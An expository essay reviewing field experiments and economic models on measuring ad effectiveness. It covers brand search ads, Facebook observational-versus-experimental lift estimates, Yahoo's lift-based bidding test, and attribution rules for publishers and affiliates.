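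In *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, Coviello, Gneezy and Götte (2017) repeated the brand-name test with Edmunds.com, a car-information website that has over $200 million in annual revenue but is much less famous than eBay. Edmunds stopped advertising on searches for its name in 105 of the 210 regions, chosen at random. According to the VoxEU column *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, the site lost more than half of the traffic that these ads had been bringing in, and about 72% in regions where the ads had supplied a large share of the traffic.

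The likely reason is that competitors had also bid on the name "Edmunds" and picked up the visitors. Experiments on Bing with thousands of brands support this explanation. Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018), in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, found that when no competitor was bidding, an ad on a brand's own name raised its clicks by only 1–4%, and by less for larger brands. Competitors that were bidding took 18–42% of a brand's clicks when it did not advertise. Simonov and Hill (2021), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, found that competitors took roughly ten times as many clicks once the brand's ad was no longer in the top position.

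The lift from the same ad on the same search depends on who else is bidding. An agent that learned the ad's value while rivals weren't bidding would have the wrong estimate as soon as they started, and its own decision to stop advertising might attract them. However, Blake and colleagues saw no competitors start bidding on eBay's name after eBay stopped advertising on it.

In an experiment on the review site Yelp, Dai and Luca (2016, *Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*) gave three months of search ads to more than 7,000 restaurants chosen at random from about 18,000. The ads increased visits to the restaurants' Yelp pages. This fits the idea that search ads help people discover businesses they don't know, although page visits, like the clicks at Edmunds and on Bing, are only a proxy for sales.

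### Fifteen experiments at Facebook

eBay's regression used totals for whole regions. Facebook has detailed data about individuals, so a statistician there might hope to remove selection bias by comparing people who are alike in everything except whether they saw the ad. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, published in a journal the following year, tested this on 15 American advertising experiments from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users.

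Each experiment had a test group and a random holdout that saw the ad auction runner-up's ad instead, similar to the ghost ads method. Comparing the two groups gave the researchers a trustworthy estimate of lift. They then ignored the holdout, as if the advertiser had never run an experiment, and estimated the same lift by comparing people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't.

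One of the experiments involved a retailer and 25.5 million users. In the test group 0.045% bought something online, compared with 0.033% in the holdout. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the effect on those who did was 0.012 / 0.37, or about 0.033 percentage points. They bought at a rate of 0.079%, which means that without the ad the rate would have been about 0.046%. The ad therefore raised their purchases by 73%. (Both Facebook studies express lift in this way, as a percentage of what the people who saw the ad would have done without it.)

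People in the test group who didn't see the ad bought at a rate of 0.025%. Comparing the two rates directly makes the ad appear to raise purchases by 216%. The paper reports 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates rather than the increase.

Gordon and colleagues then used several standard methods to correct for differences between the two groups in age, sex, number of friends, neighbourhood, phone type, recent Facebook activity, and a score that summarised thousands of other variables. The corrections helped a lot for this retailer. With all these variables included, the estimates ranged from 37% to 100%, and one, at 74%, almost exactly matched the experimental result.

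In other experiments the same methods failed. One ad had a true lift of 2.4%, and the closest estimate was 1,306%. For another ad with the same true lift, nearly all the methods gave negative estimates. In seven of the 14 experiments that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Some of those factors exaggerate the error, because six of the 14 true lifts were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a small error is a large multiple of a number near zero. But that doesn't explain an estimate of 1,306%. No method was reliably the best, so an advertiser without an experiment couldn't have known which estimate to believe.

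The usual checks did not reveal the problem either. After matching, the people who had seen the ad and those who hadn't were almost identical in every recorded characteristic. They must still have differed in some way that Facebook's systems had detected but that was missing from the researchers' data.

### How a delivery algorithm creates selection bias

People's browsing habits and competition between advertisers create selection bias at Facebook, as they do elsewhere. Gordon and colleagues say Facebook's delivery system adds to this bias by learning during the campaign which kinds of people do what the advertiser wants and raising the bids for them.

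Even if an advertiser chooses its audience at random, a comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't can be biased, because the platform still chooses who in that audience sees it. The better the platform predicts who will buy, the larger the bias can be. In the experiment with the 1,306% estimate, only 6.6% of the test group saw the ad, and they bought at about 40 times the rate of the rest. The researchers suspect that showing the ad to so few people let the system be highly selective in picking likely buyers.

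The bias can also go the other way. If the advertiser asks for clicks, the system selects people who click a lot, who may be less likely than others to buy.

The corrections worked better for sign-ups and page views than for purchases. Hardly anyone reaches a special registration page without the ad, so selection can bias the estimate only slightly.

### Five thousand features

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data and newer methods would solve the problem, using 663 Facebook experiments and over 5,000 features. According to the paper's 2022 preprint, the features included people's interests, their recent activity, their previous conversions with the same advertiser and, most importantly, Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond to the ad.

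The researchers used two methods, both built on neural networks. In *stratified propensity score matching*, a model used the features to estimate how likely each person was to see the ad. The researchers then sorted people into 100 bands by this probability, compared those in each band who saw the ad with those who didn't, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands where more people saw it.

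*Double machine learning* adds a second model, which predicts whether each person will convert. The basic idea is to subtract both predictions from what actually happened, then check whether people who saw the ad despite a low predicted chance of seeing it also bought more often than predicted. The researchers train the models on two thirds of the people and make predictions for the remaining third, so that a model can't memorise the outcomes it has to predict.

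Both methods assume that, among people with the same features, those who saw the ad would have been just as likely to buy without it as those who didn't see it.

Double machine learning did better overall, but neither method did well. The table shows the published medians, with errors in percentage points of lift.

| Stage of buying | Typical outcome | Median true lift | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
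| Early | Viewing a product page | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle | Putting an item in the basket | 19% | 107 points |
| Late | Buying | 6% | 62 points |

At the late stage, which matters most to the advertiser, the typical error was about ten times the typical effect. Most estimates were too high, but some were far too low. The experiments were noisy too, which must explain some of the disagreement. But in the preprint, which has slightly different medians, about three quarters of the double machine learning estimates differed from the experimental result by more than chance could explain.

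The errors were larger in campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and smaller where few people would have converted without the ad. We would expect this pattern if the errors come from sales that would have happened anyway.

### What the logs leave out

Facebook decides in a fraction of a second whether to show an ad, each time a slot opens on someone's page. The ad has to enter the auction, win it, and then appear on the screen. The outcome depends on the platform's latest prediction about that person, the rival bids, and how much of each advertiser's budget is left. A statistician would need these inputs for every auction to reproduce this selection.

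Facebook did not keep the data its delivery system used in each auction. Many of the 5,000 features described the user on the Sunday before the campaign began, and the prediction of how likely the user was to respond came from the first auction in which the ad was considered. If someone started looking for a new sofa ten days later, the delivery system could react, but the researchers' data would not include the change. Gordon and colleagues think the main problem was this missing information, not the choice of statistical model. They doubt that platforms will start to record it all, since Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points.

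They cite some evidence for their diagnosis. In work from 2021, Tunuguntla bought ads through his own bidding system, so he had a record of every bid, and his estimate agreed with an experiment. But that is a single case on a much simpler system. Their other proposed remedies are to use accidental variation in how the platform spreads out an advertiser's budget, or to add some randomness on purpose, for instance by running experiments on some campaigns and using the results to predict lift in others.

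The researchers had ties to Facebook. In the study of 15 experiments, two of the four authors worked there, and the two academics, Gordon and Zettelmeyer, received no payment. For the larger study, both academics became part-time employees, at three hours a week, to get access to the data. Moakler worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, and owned its stock. A company that sells ads gains nothing from evidence that the usual methods exaggerate the ads' effects. But Facebook also offers advertisers experiments on its own platform, and the conclusion that only experiments are reliable makes advertisers more dependent on the ones it offers.

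### Learning from another optimiser's logs

An agent trained on these logs would be in the same position as the researchers. It would even have an advantage over an agent that learns only from credited conversions, because the logs include purchases by people who did not see the ad. In the simple model at the start, counting those purchases made the baseline rate cancel out. But that model assumed that the people who saw the ad and the people who didn't had the same baseline rate. If another program chose who saw it, using information that the agent doesn't have, then among people who look the same to the agent the apparent lift is:

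t(x) + (baseline rate of those shown the ad − baseline rate of those not shown it)

Suppose 10,000 people look identical in the log, but 1,000 of them are likely buyers with a baseline purchase rate of 20%, and the other 9,000 have a baseline rate of 1%. The platform can partly tell the two groups apart, and it shows a useless ad to 800 of the likely buyers and 1,800 of the others.

| | People | Conversions | Conversion rate |
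|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ad | 2,600 | 178 | 6.8% |
| Did not see it | 7,400 | 112 | 1.5% |

The agent concludes that the ad adds 5.3 percentage points. It would also rate the ad highest for the audiences in which the old system was best at finding buyers, and spend its money there, although the ad has no effect on any audience.

If the log recorded which people the platform had considered likely buyers, the agent could compare the likely buyers who saw the ad with those who didn't. Of the 800 who saw it, 160 bought, and of the 200 who didn't, 40 bought. Both rates are 20%, so the agent would learn that the ad does nothing. This works only because the platform left some likely buyers without the ad. If it had shown the ad to all of them and to nobody else, the agent couldn't learn the ad's effect even from a complete log.

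## Yahoo's two bidders: what a bidding program learns from credited sales

At eBay and Facebook, researchers measured ads that had already run. A bidding program also uses its estimate of what an ad is worth to determine who sees the next one. In *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2016) tested two such programs on Yahoo's advertising system. One based its bids on how likely each person was to convert, the other on how much the ad would raise that likelihood.

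### How the usual bidder sets its price

Many advertisers hire a company called a demand-side platform to bid for ad space at auction. Under one common contract, the advertiser pays the platform only for credited conversions, at a fixed sum each. Last-touch credit determines which conversions count. The platform pays for the ad space, so its profit is the advertiser's payments minus that cost.

Before each auction, the platform's program predicts the probability that the person will convert after seeing the ad. In the notation used earlier, this is p0(x) + t(x), the baseline rate plus the lift. The program bids

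payment per conversion × (p0(x) + t(x))

This is what the platform can expect to earn from showing the ad, as long as it gets the credit whenever the person converts. In the auctions Xu and colleagues consider, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the ad is worth to the bidder. A higher bid would only win additional auctions at a loss, and a lower one would miss some profitable ones. Xu and colleagues call the usual method value-based bidding.

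In the Yahoo example, the platform earns $100 per credited conversion and can bid to show an ad to two users. User A has a 4% chance of converting if she sees the ad and a 3% chance if she doesn't. User B's chances are 2% and 0.1%. The highest rival bid for each user is $3.50. The value-based bidder offers $4 for A and $2 for B, so it wins only A.

| | Platform buys user A | Platform buys user B |
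|---|---|---|
| Expected conversions from both users | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Conversions caused by the ad | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Advertiser pays the platform | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Platform pays for the ad space | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Platform's profit | $0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Advertiser's cost per extra conversion | $400 | $105 |

Buying user B would give the advertiser almost twice as many extra conversions for half the money, but the platform would lose $1.50. If the advertiser suspects that it is paying for sales it would have had anyway, offering less per conversion doesn't solve the problem, because that lowers both bids in the same proportion. At $50 per conversion, the program bids $2 for A and $1 for B, so A still comes first.

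As with the Yahoo retailers, likely buyers are easier to find than the ad's effects. To show at three standard errors that people like A convert more often than people like B after seeing the ad, a program needs about 1,300 people of each kind. To show that the ad has a larger effect on people like B, it needs about 9,800 people in each of four groups (each kind with and without the ad), which is 15 times as many people in total.

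### Why bidding on lift causes more conversions

A lift-based bidder bids in proportion to t(x) alone. Xu and colleagues prove that if a value-based and a lift-based bidder receive the same number of credited conversions, the lift-based bidder has caused more of them. They assume that these two are the only bidders and that every auction is for a different person.

Suppose the value-based bidder offers α·(p0 + t) and the lift-based bidder offers β·t, where α and β are fixed prices. The value-based bidder wins whenever

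t / (p0 + t) < α / β

The left side is the share of such a person's conversions that the ad causes. The value-based bidder therefore wins people when this share is below α/β, and the lift-based bidder wins them when it is above.

If the two prices are set so that each bidder is credited with C conversions, the value-based bidder's ads caused less than α/β of its conversions, and the lift-based bidder's ads caused more than α/β of its own. The lift-based bidder therefore caused more conversions, as Xu and colleagues set out to prove. The two methods lead to the same purchases only if the ad causes the same share of conversions in everybody.

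Under the same assumptions, a platform would have a reason to object. The winner of each auction pays the loser's bid, so the lift-based bidder pays α·(p0 + t) for each person it wins, for a total of αC. The value-based bidder pays β·t, which is less than α·(p0 + t) for everyone it wins, so its total is below αC. The advertiser pays both bidders the same amount, so the lift-based bidder earns less.

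The proof assumes that both bidders know p0 and t exactly. In practice a program has to estimate t, and if two people have the same true lift, it will bid more for the one whose lift it has overestimated. If the estimates are noisy enough, ranking people by estimated lift could be worse than ranking them by how likely they are to convert.

### Paying for the share that the ad causes

A platform can't always count on getting the credit, particularly when several platforms buy ads for the same advertiser. Xu and colleagues point out that a profit-seeking platform should allow for this and bid

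payment per conversion × (p0 + t) × probability of getting the credit

The advertiser controls the last factor, the probability of getting the credit, through its credit rule. The whole bid is proportional to t only if this probability is proportional to t/(p0 + t), so that p0 + t cancels out. Under any other rule, the platform gains by bidding more for some people than their lift justifies. Lewis and Wong later proposed the same share.

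In the example, the share is 0.01/0.04, or 25%, for user A and 0.019/0.02, or 95%, for user B. The payment per conversion must also rise, because at $100 the platform would bid only $1.00 for A and $1.90 for B and win neither auction. At $200 it bids $2.00 for A and $3.80 for B. It buys B for $3.50 and expects $3.80 from the advertiser, for a profit of 30 cents. The advertiser now pays $200 for each extra conversion, half of what it paid under last-touch credit.

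Xu and colleagues conclude that this is the only way to move a profit-seeking platform to lift-based bidding. That is true of contracts that pay per conversion, but an advertiser could also measure lift with a holdout and pay the platform for that lift. Either way, someone has to estimate lift, and a platform that supplied the estimates would profit from inflating them.

### How the program predicted lift

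Nobody can observe one person's lift, so an advertising log contains no examples of it for a program to learn from. Xu and colleagues trained a single model to predict conversions from a person's age, location and recent history, including searches, page views and the number of ads already seen from the same advertiser. At each auction, the program made two predictions, one from the person's actual history and one with another ad added to it, and used the difference as its estimate of lift.

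Earlier models were trained only on data from people who had seen or clicked an ad. Xu and colleagues instead picked random moments in the histories of all users and checked whether a conversion followed within the next few hours or days. They could do this because advertisers put a "pixel" on their websites, a small piece of code that reports every conversion to the platform, whether or not the person had seen an ad. In their campaigns, usually more than 90% of conversions came from people the platform had not recently shown the advertiser's ads.

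This gave the program data on baseline rates, but not from a randomised comparison. If earlier bidding had favoured likely buyers, the model could attribute their higher conversion rate to the ads, as with the logs from Facebook's delivery system. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* describes no correction for this bias. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) adds models of how likely each person was to see the ad, and other later bidders learned from randomised comparisons.

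The lift-based bidder also had to bid more per unit of lift. Lift is only part of the conversion probability, so if the bidder had multiplied the usual payment by lift, it would rarely have won against platforms that bid on the full probability. Xu and colleagues therefore scaled up the payment by the ratio of the average conversion probability to the average lift.

### The test on five advertisers

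Xu and colleagues randomly divided users into three equal groups for each of five advertisers. One group, the holdout, saw no ads from the platform. The value-based bidder bought ads for the second group, and the lift-based bidder bought ads for the third. Each advertiser split its budget evenly between the two bidders, which spent all of it in a week. The researchers counted every conversion in each group for three weeks from the start. Any conversions the second or third group had beyond the holdout's total were extra.

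| Advertiser | Conversions without ads | Credited to each bidder | Extra, value-based bidder | Extra, lift-based bidder | Lift-based bidder's additional spending on ad space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 50 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 823 | 80 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 240 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,892 | 200 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5,610 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

Both bidders had the same budget and the same payment per conversion, so by design they received the same number of credited conversions. An advertiser who looked only at credited conversions would have seen no difference between them. But for each of the five advertisers, the lift-based bidder caused roughly two to five times as many extra conversions as the other bidder.

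Credited conversions were also a poor measure of the size of the effect. For advertiser 3, each bidder was credited with 240 conversions, but one produced only 39 extra conversions and the other 71. For advertiser 5, the credited counts were far too low. For advertiser 4, the 200 credited conversions were too many for one bidder and too few for the other. Xu and colleagues don't explain why ads sometimes got too little credit. Conversions may have continued after the budgets ran out, or a different platform may have shown the last ad before the sale and received the credit.

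The published counts of credited conversions are equal for the two bidders, but the value-based bidder had a lower cost. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), a survey of the field, instead states that the value-based bidder received more of the credited conversions.

The lift-based bidder spent more on ad space than the value-based bidder for every advertiser but earned the same payments. For advertiser 5, the space cost $4,205 more and the ads caused 1,583 more conversions. An agent rewarded with the platform's profit, payments minus costs, would have learned to prefer the value-based bidder in all five cases.

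The lift-based bidder showed more ads, so some of the additional conversions must have come from the higher spending. But for advertiser 5, spending on ad space rose by 22% while extra conversions rose by 144%. The lift-based bidder also paid 3–17% less per ad. Xu and colleagues attribute this to weaker competition, because other platforms were bidding for the likely buyers. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) reports a much larger saving in another comparison, where a lift-based system paid 24–30% as much per ad as the usual kind.

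### How much of the difference could be chance

Xu and colleagues give no standard errors, but they can be estimated roughly by treating each conversion as an independent event. The standard error of a count is then about its square root, and the standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum. For advertiser 1, the two bidders' groups had 826 and 714 conversions, a difference of 112 with a standard error of √1,540, or about 39.

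| Advertiser | Lift-based minus value-based | Rough standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 39 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 84 | 43 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 32 | 55 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 455 | 67 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1,583 | 122 | 12.9 |

The bidders clearly differ for advertisers 4 and 5. The evidence is weaker for advertisers 1 and 2, and the difference for advertiser 3 could easily be due to chance. If the bidders were equally good, the lift-based bidder would come out ahead for all five advertisers about one time in 32.

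These standard errors are probably too small, because Xu and colleagues counted conversion reports from the pixel, and one person can trigger several. If every buyer had triggered four, the standard errors would double. The difference for advertiser 1 would then be only 1.4 standard errors, but the differences for advertisers 4 and 5 would still be 3.4 and 6.5.

In the clearest cases, the credit rule's errors are also too large for chance to explain. For advertiser 3, adding two rough standard errors to the estimates gives 147 extra conversions for the value-based bidder and 180 for the other, both well below the 240 credited. For advertiser 5, subtracting two gives 876 and 2,445, both well above 500. Noise is still a problem, because with the value-based bidder, the ads' effect is more than two standard errors above zero only for advertiser 5.

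The test has other limits. Xu and colleagues don't say how they selected the five advertisers, and most of the researchers worked at Yahoo, which sold the service they were testing. Still, a platform has little to gain from showing that its usual bidder is worse for advertisers and that the better one costs more to run.

### Retargeting and the people who respond

How much value-based bidding harms an advertiser depends on who responds to the ads. In the theoretical model of Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, the advertiser and the platform agree on whom to target if the people most likely to buy anyway also respond most to the ads. If the ads work best on people who are unlikely to buy otherwise, the platform targets people the advertiser doesn't want to pay for.

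The platform may pay too much even when both ways of counting favor the same customer. Suppose the loyal customer from the first example, with a baseline rate of 10%, had a lift of 5 percentage points, more than the newcomer's 4. Both ways of counting would then rank the loyal customer first. But if the advertiser pays its full profit of $50 per credited conversion, the platform will bid up to $7.50 for an ad that is worth $2.50 to the advertiser.

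Frick and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 208,538 people to test which case applied. The campaign showed ads to people who had already visited the advertiser's website, a practice called retargeting. The platform targeted people who were more likely to buy, because its contract rewarded it for doing so. They found no evidence that the ads worked better on people with a higher baseline purchase rate, so the platform's bidding was not the best for the advertiser.

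An earlier version of the study in Frick's doctoral thesis, *The Implications of Advertising Personalization for Firms, Consumers, and Ad Platforms*, covered 20,918 people over seven weeks. A random 80% were eligible for the ads of a large European online shop, and the other 20% for a charity's ads. The platform optimised its bids for both groups together to avoid picking different kinds of people for each, which had happened with the shoe and turtle ads. The shop's ads increased purchases, and the platform bid more for likely buyers, but the ads' effect did not clearly increase with the bid.

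That doesn't rule out such an increase, because the thesis's estimate of the effect on the odds of buying has a wide margin of error. For people whose bids were one standard deviation above the average, the effect could have been anywhere from about 40% to 170% of the average effect.

An equal rise in the odds of buying also doesn't mean an equal rise in purchases. The ads raised the odds by about 19%. If they did so for everyone, a person with a 3% baseline rate would gain about half a percentage point and a person with a 10% baseline rate about 1.7 points. Likely buyers would then have the largest increase in purchase probability, which is what matters for profit, and the two aims would coincide. However, a separate graph in the thesis shows no upward trend in that increase across bid levels. This supports Frick's conclusion, although each point rests on only a tenth of the sample.

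In the published study, Frick and colleagues estimate that the platform's bidding reduced both the advertiser's profit and total welfare. They propose that the advertiser estimate each person's baseline rate and response to the ads, and let the platform bid only on people for whom the ads are profitable. The platform could keep its contract and its program, but it could no longer spend the advertiser's money on likely buyers whom the ads don't influence. These estimates are hard to get, because in the Yahoo experiments a million people were often too few to measure even the average effect precisely.

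Another experiment compared retargeting with ads for new audiences, using $5.7 million of Google and Facebook ads for a mattress company. According to the American Marketing Association's *Ad Retargeting is Overrated*, the ads for new audiences consistently had higher returns, although retargeting looked better in the platforms' own reports. The researchers suggest that people often take a couple of weeks to choose a mattress, see dozens of retargeting ads in the meantime and click on one before buying. Last-touch credit then goes to that ad rather than the one that first interested them. However, retargeting clearly raised sales for the sports retailer in the first ghost ads experiment.

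### Exploiting a credit rule without knowing it

A value-based bidder, like the agent in the first example, exploits the credit rule without modelling it. It only multiplies the predicted probability of a conversion by a price, so it would make the same bids if the ads had caused every conversion it predicted.

*Robust label attribution for real-time bidding* (Bompaire, Désir and Heymann, 2021) shows how a program can learn a similar error from the way engineers prepare its training data. The advertiser reports a reward for each person, but the program has to learn the value of each ad. Engineers usually label the last ad with the whole reward and all earlier ads with zero. In the paper's example, one kind of ad persuades people to buy, and a second kind persuades nobody but always appears just before a purchase, as search ads often do.

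Suppose 1,000 people see the first ad, 100 of them decide to buy, and those 100 see the second ad on their way to the shop. The labels credit the first ad with no conversions from 1,000 showings and the second with 100 from 100. A program trained on these labels bids less and less for the first ad, which works, and more for the second, which doesn't. Eventually fewer people decide to buy, and the platform's own payments fall too. A program that accounted for the credit rule would have kept buying the first ad, even if its only goal was credited sales, because that ad creates the sales that the second ad is credited with.

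Bompaire and colleagues propose valuing each ad by what it adds to the ads a person has already seen. On a large dataset from Criteo, where two of them worked, this method did better than last-touch labels. But it takes the advertiser's credit rule as fixed and helps the bidder predict the reward under that rule. If the rule credits sales to people who would have bought anyway, a bidder with better predictions can still earn money by finding those people.

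A program can also model the credit rule explicitly. If it estimated the probability of getting the credit, as in Xu and colleagues' formula, it would tend to bid more for ads likely to be the last before a sale. The people who run a platform may also understand the rule and keep the value-based bidder because it is more profitable, just as some publishers and other ad sellers deliberately adapt to the rule. An advertiser would struggle to tell from the bids alone whether anyone had intended the result.

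## Publishers and affiliates that adapt to the credit rule

Yahoo's value-based bidder exploited the credit rule by favouring likely buyers, although it wasn't designed to do so. A publisher (a website that sells ad space) can exploit the rule deliberately. It often knows more about its visitors than the advertiser does, and it makes the final choice of which ad each visitor sees. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) studies what happens when publishers work out how the credit for past sales affects an advertiser's future bids.

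### Two users and the next bid

Huang's example has two equally common kinds of user. User A always converts, with or without the ad. User B never converts without the ad and converts half the time after seeing it. The publisher can tell them apart but the advertiser can't, so the advertiser has to bid the same amount for both. The advertiser uses last-touch credit, and this publisher's ad always comes last. For each showing of the ad, the advertiser bids

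$4 × credited conversions per person who saw the ad

where $4 is what it aims to pay per conversion. In the first period it has no data, so it assumes a rate of 50% and bids $2. In the second period it uses the rate from the first.

Huang's example leaves out the publisher's costs. Suppose each showing costs the publisher $1, because it has to turn down another ad. In the second period it shows the ad to both users, since there is no later bid to influence. With one user of each kind per period, its choices in the first period lead to these results:

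| Who sees the ad in the first period | Credited conversion rate | Next bid | Publisher's profit over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100% | $4 | $7 |
| A and B | 75% | $3 | $6 |
| B only | 50% | $2 | $3 |
| Nobody | No data | $2 | $2 |

The publisher does best by showing the ad only to A, on whom it has no effect. Withholding it from B costs the publisher $1 in the first period but raises the price of both ads in the second period by $1. Yahoo's bidder never gave up a profitable ad to influence a later price.

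Over the two periods, the advertiser pays $10 for half an extra conversion, or $20 per extra conversion. But its reports show 2.5 credited conversions at $4 each, exactly its target. If the publisher had shown the ad only to B in both periods, at $2 per period, the advertiser would have paid $4 per extra conversion.

After the first period, everyone who saw the ad has converted and nobody else has, so comparing the two groups would make the ad seem to work perfectly. A randomised holdout would show that it had no effect on A. If the advertiser based its bids on lift measured with a holdout, showing the ad only to A would reduce the next bid to zero, and the publisher would earn most by showing it only to B.

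Huang points out that none of this has to be deliberate. Publishers use programs that choose ads to maximise long-term revenue, and such a program could arrive at the same strategy by itself.

### A contract hidden in the bids

Huang's full model has several publishers and no final period. For each user, a publisher gives up something by showing this ad, such as the income from another ad. Only the publisher knows this opportunity cost. After each period, the advertiser calculates every publisher's credited conversion rate and adjusts its bids.

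Huang proves that once bids have settled down, publishers behave as if the advertiser had offered them a fixed contract. Under rules such as last-touch credit, the contract pays a publisher the following amount for each ad it shows:

(1 − η)·b + η·v·(share of the credit)

Here b is the bid and v is the bid divided by the credited conversion rate. The share of the credit is zero if the user doesn't convert. The weight η depends on how strongly future bids respond to credited conversions and how much the publisher cares about the future. If bids are proportional to the credited conversion rate, and the publisher values future income as much as present income, η is 1. In that case, paying for every ad doesn't protect the advertiser, because the publisher still acts as though it earned money only from credited conversions.

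Choosing a credit rule means choosing one of these contracts, so Huang looked for the most profitable one. Under the model's conditions, the advertiser should pay a publisher only if the user converts and no other publisher showed that user the ad.

Huang assumes that when a user's attention is cheap at one publisher, it tends to be cheap at the others too. Suppose an advertiser used to pay a publisher 10 cents for every ad and now pays 20 cents, but only if no other publisher showed the user the ad. For a user who costs the publisher 10 cents, the other publisher shows the ad half the time, so the expected payment is still 10 cents. For a user who costs 2 cents, the other publisher shows it 80% of the time, so the expected payment falls to 4 cents. Both users still see the ad, but the advertiser now pays less for the user who costs 2 cents.

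If expensive users are more likely to convert, the advertiser saves more money by also making payment depend on a conversion. If costs at different publishers moved in opposite directions, the best rule would be the reverse, and the advertiser should pay only when all the publishers had shown the ad.

### The experiment and the simulation

To estimate these costs, Huang spent seven days in 2023 bidding at two large publishers on behalf of an unnamed online service. Half of the bids were high enough to win almost every auction, and the other half were random amounts between zero and that level. After each win, the exchange reported the lowest bid that would have won, which Huang treats as the publisher's opportunity cost. Because some bids lost, some people saw an ad from only one publisher or from neither. The data cover 117,905 people who visited both publishers. There were too few purchases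 to analyse, so Huang counted a visit to the advertiser's website as a conversion.

Costs at the two publishers tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.24 between their logarithms. Huang then fitted the model to the data and simulated the advertiser's ROI under several credit rules, using the same budget throughout and the best settings for each rule.

Two of these rules try to measure what each publisher contributed. Causal credit gives a publisher the difference between the conversion rate with its ad and the rate without it, leaving the other publisher's ad in place. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, imagines adding the publishers one at a time. Each gets the increase in conversions when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With two publishers, the credit for publisher 1 is

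½·(r12 − r2) + ½·(r1 − r0)

where r12 is the conversion rate after both ads, r1 and r2 are the rates after only one, and r0 is the rate after none. Among people who visited publisher 1 first, there were 5.89 conversions per 1,000 people who saw both ads, 2.09 per 1,000 who saw only publisher 1's, 1.92 per 1,000 who saw only publisher 2's, and none among those who saw neither. Applying the rules to these rates gives the following credits for every 1,000 people who saw both ads:

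| Rule | Credit to publisher 1 | Credit to publisher 2 | Simulated ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 0 | 5.89 | 121% |
| First touch | 5.89 | 0 | 123% |
| Equal shares | 2.95 | 2.95 | 110% |
| Causal | 3.97 | 3.80 | 110% |
| Shapley value | 3.03 | 2.86 | 110% |
| Huang's rule | 0 | 0 | 147% |

Huang puts the gain from the new rule at 20–40%. This is a relative increase, such as the one from 121% to 147%.

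The gain is a prediction from a simulation that treats the fitted model as exact. The experiment couldn't show how publishers adapt to a credit rule, because Huang's bids were random and didn't respond to earlier conversions. As of the 2024 draft, a test of the new rule in a real campaign was still being planned.

The advertiser gains by paying less for cheap ad space, not by avoiding people who would have converted anyway. None of the 5,740 people who saw neither ad visited the advertiser's website, so there were hardly any such people to avoid. Huang's rule would not solve the problem of users A and B either. The only publisher in that example is always alone in showing the ad, so it would still earn money from A's purchases.

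### Measuring well and rewarding well

First-touch and last-touch credit don't try to measure an ad's effect, but they did better in the simulation than rules designed to measure it. Huang's explanation is that they are closer to the best contract, which pays neither publisher when both show the ad. A single-touch rule pays only one of them, and the other rules pay both. Causal credit pays especially well, giving 7.77 credits for 5.89 conversions, because in this group the two ads' combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

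Measuring what an ad contributed is different from setting the publisher's reward, which is meant to change what the publisher does next without costing too much. An advertiser could know exactly what each ad contributed and still overpay if the publisher would have shown it for less.

*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) also warns that more accurate measurement may not be more profitable, but finds that the Shapley value does better than last-touch credit. In Berman's model, an advertiser bids against rivals for ads at two publishers. The publishers only run the auctions. Nobody knows in advance which publishers a person will visit, or in what order. The advertiser sets its bid at each publisher to maximise the profit credited to that publisher. The main results assume that a second ad has less effect than the first.

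Suppose the first ad a person sees has a 10% chance of producing a conversion and the second a 5% chance. If 100 people see both, there are 15 conversions. Last-touch credit assigns each conversion to the ad seen just before it, so the earlier publisher gets 10 and the later one gets 5. But without the earlier ad, the later one would have been the first these people saw and would have produced 10 conversions, so the earlier ad added only 5. An advertiser who relies on last-touch credit therefore bids too much for the earlier ad and buys too many ads.

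The Shapley value gives each publisher ½·(15 − 10) + ½·(10 − 0), or 7.5 conversions. That is still more than 5, but it reduces the excess credit for the earlier ad. When second ads have less effect, Berman finds no case in which last-touch credit is more profitable than both the Shapley value and using no credit rule, and sometimes using no rule is best.

An earlier version, Berman's *Beyond the Last Touch* (2015), uses a different model, in which publishers decide how many ads to show and know who would buy anyway. With last-touch credit, publishers show ads to these buyers to collect the commission. If there are enough of these buyers, they see more ads than the people whom ads can persuade. Shapley credit subtracts the baseline purchase rate, so publishers have no reason to target people who would buy anyway.

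The subtraction depends on an accurate estimate of the baseline rate. The advertiser needs a conversion rate for the people who saw each combination of publishers, including none, and with eight publishers there are 256 combinations. If the publishers choose who ends up in each group, these rates can be as misleading as the comparison of users A and B.

Berman applied a version of the method to a British car-rental campaign from 2013 with eight publishers. Last-touch credit had assigned them 6,030 conversions, and the Shapley calculation moved more than 1,000 of these to the baseline. This suggests publishers were getting credit for sales they didn't cause. But the estimate comes from ordinary campaign records, and if the publishers had picked likely buyers, the true number of such sales could be higher.

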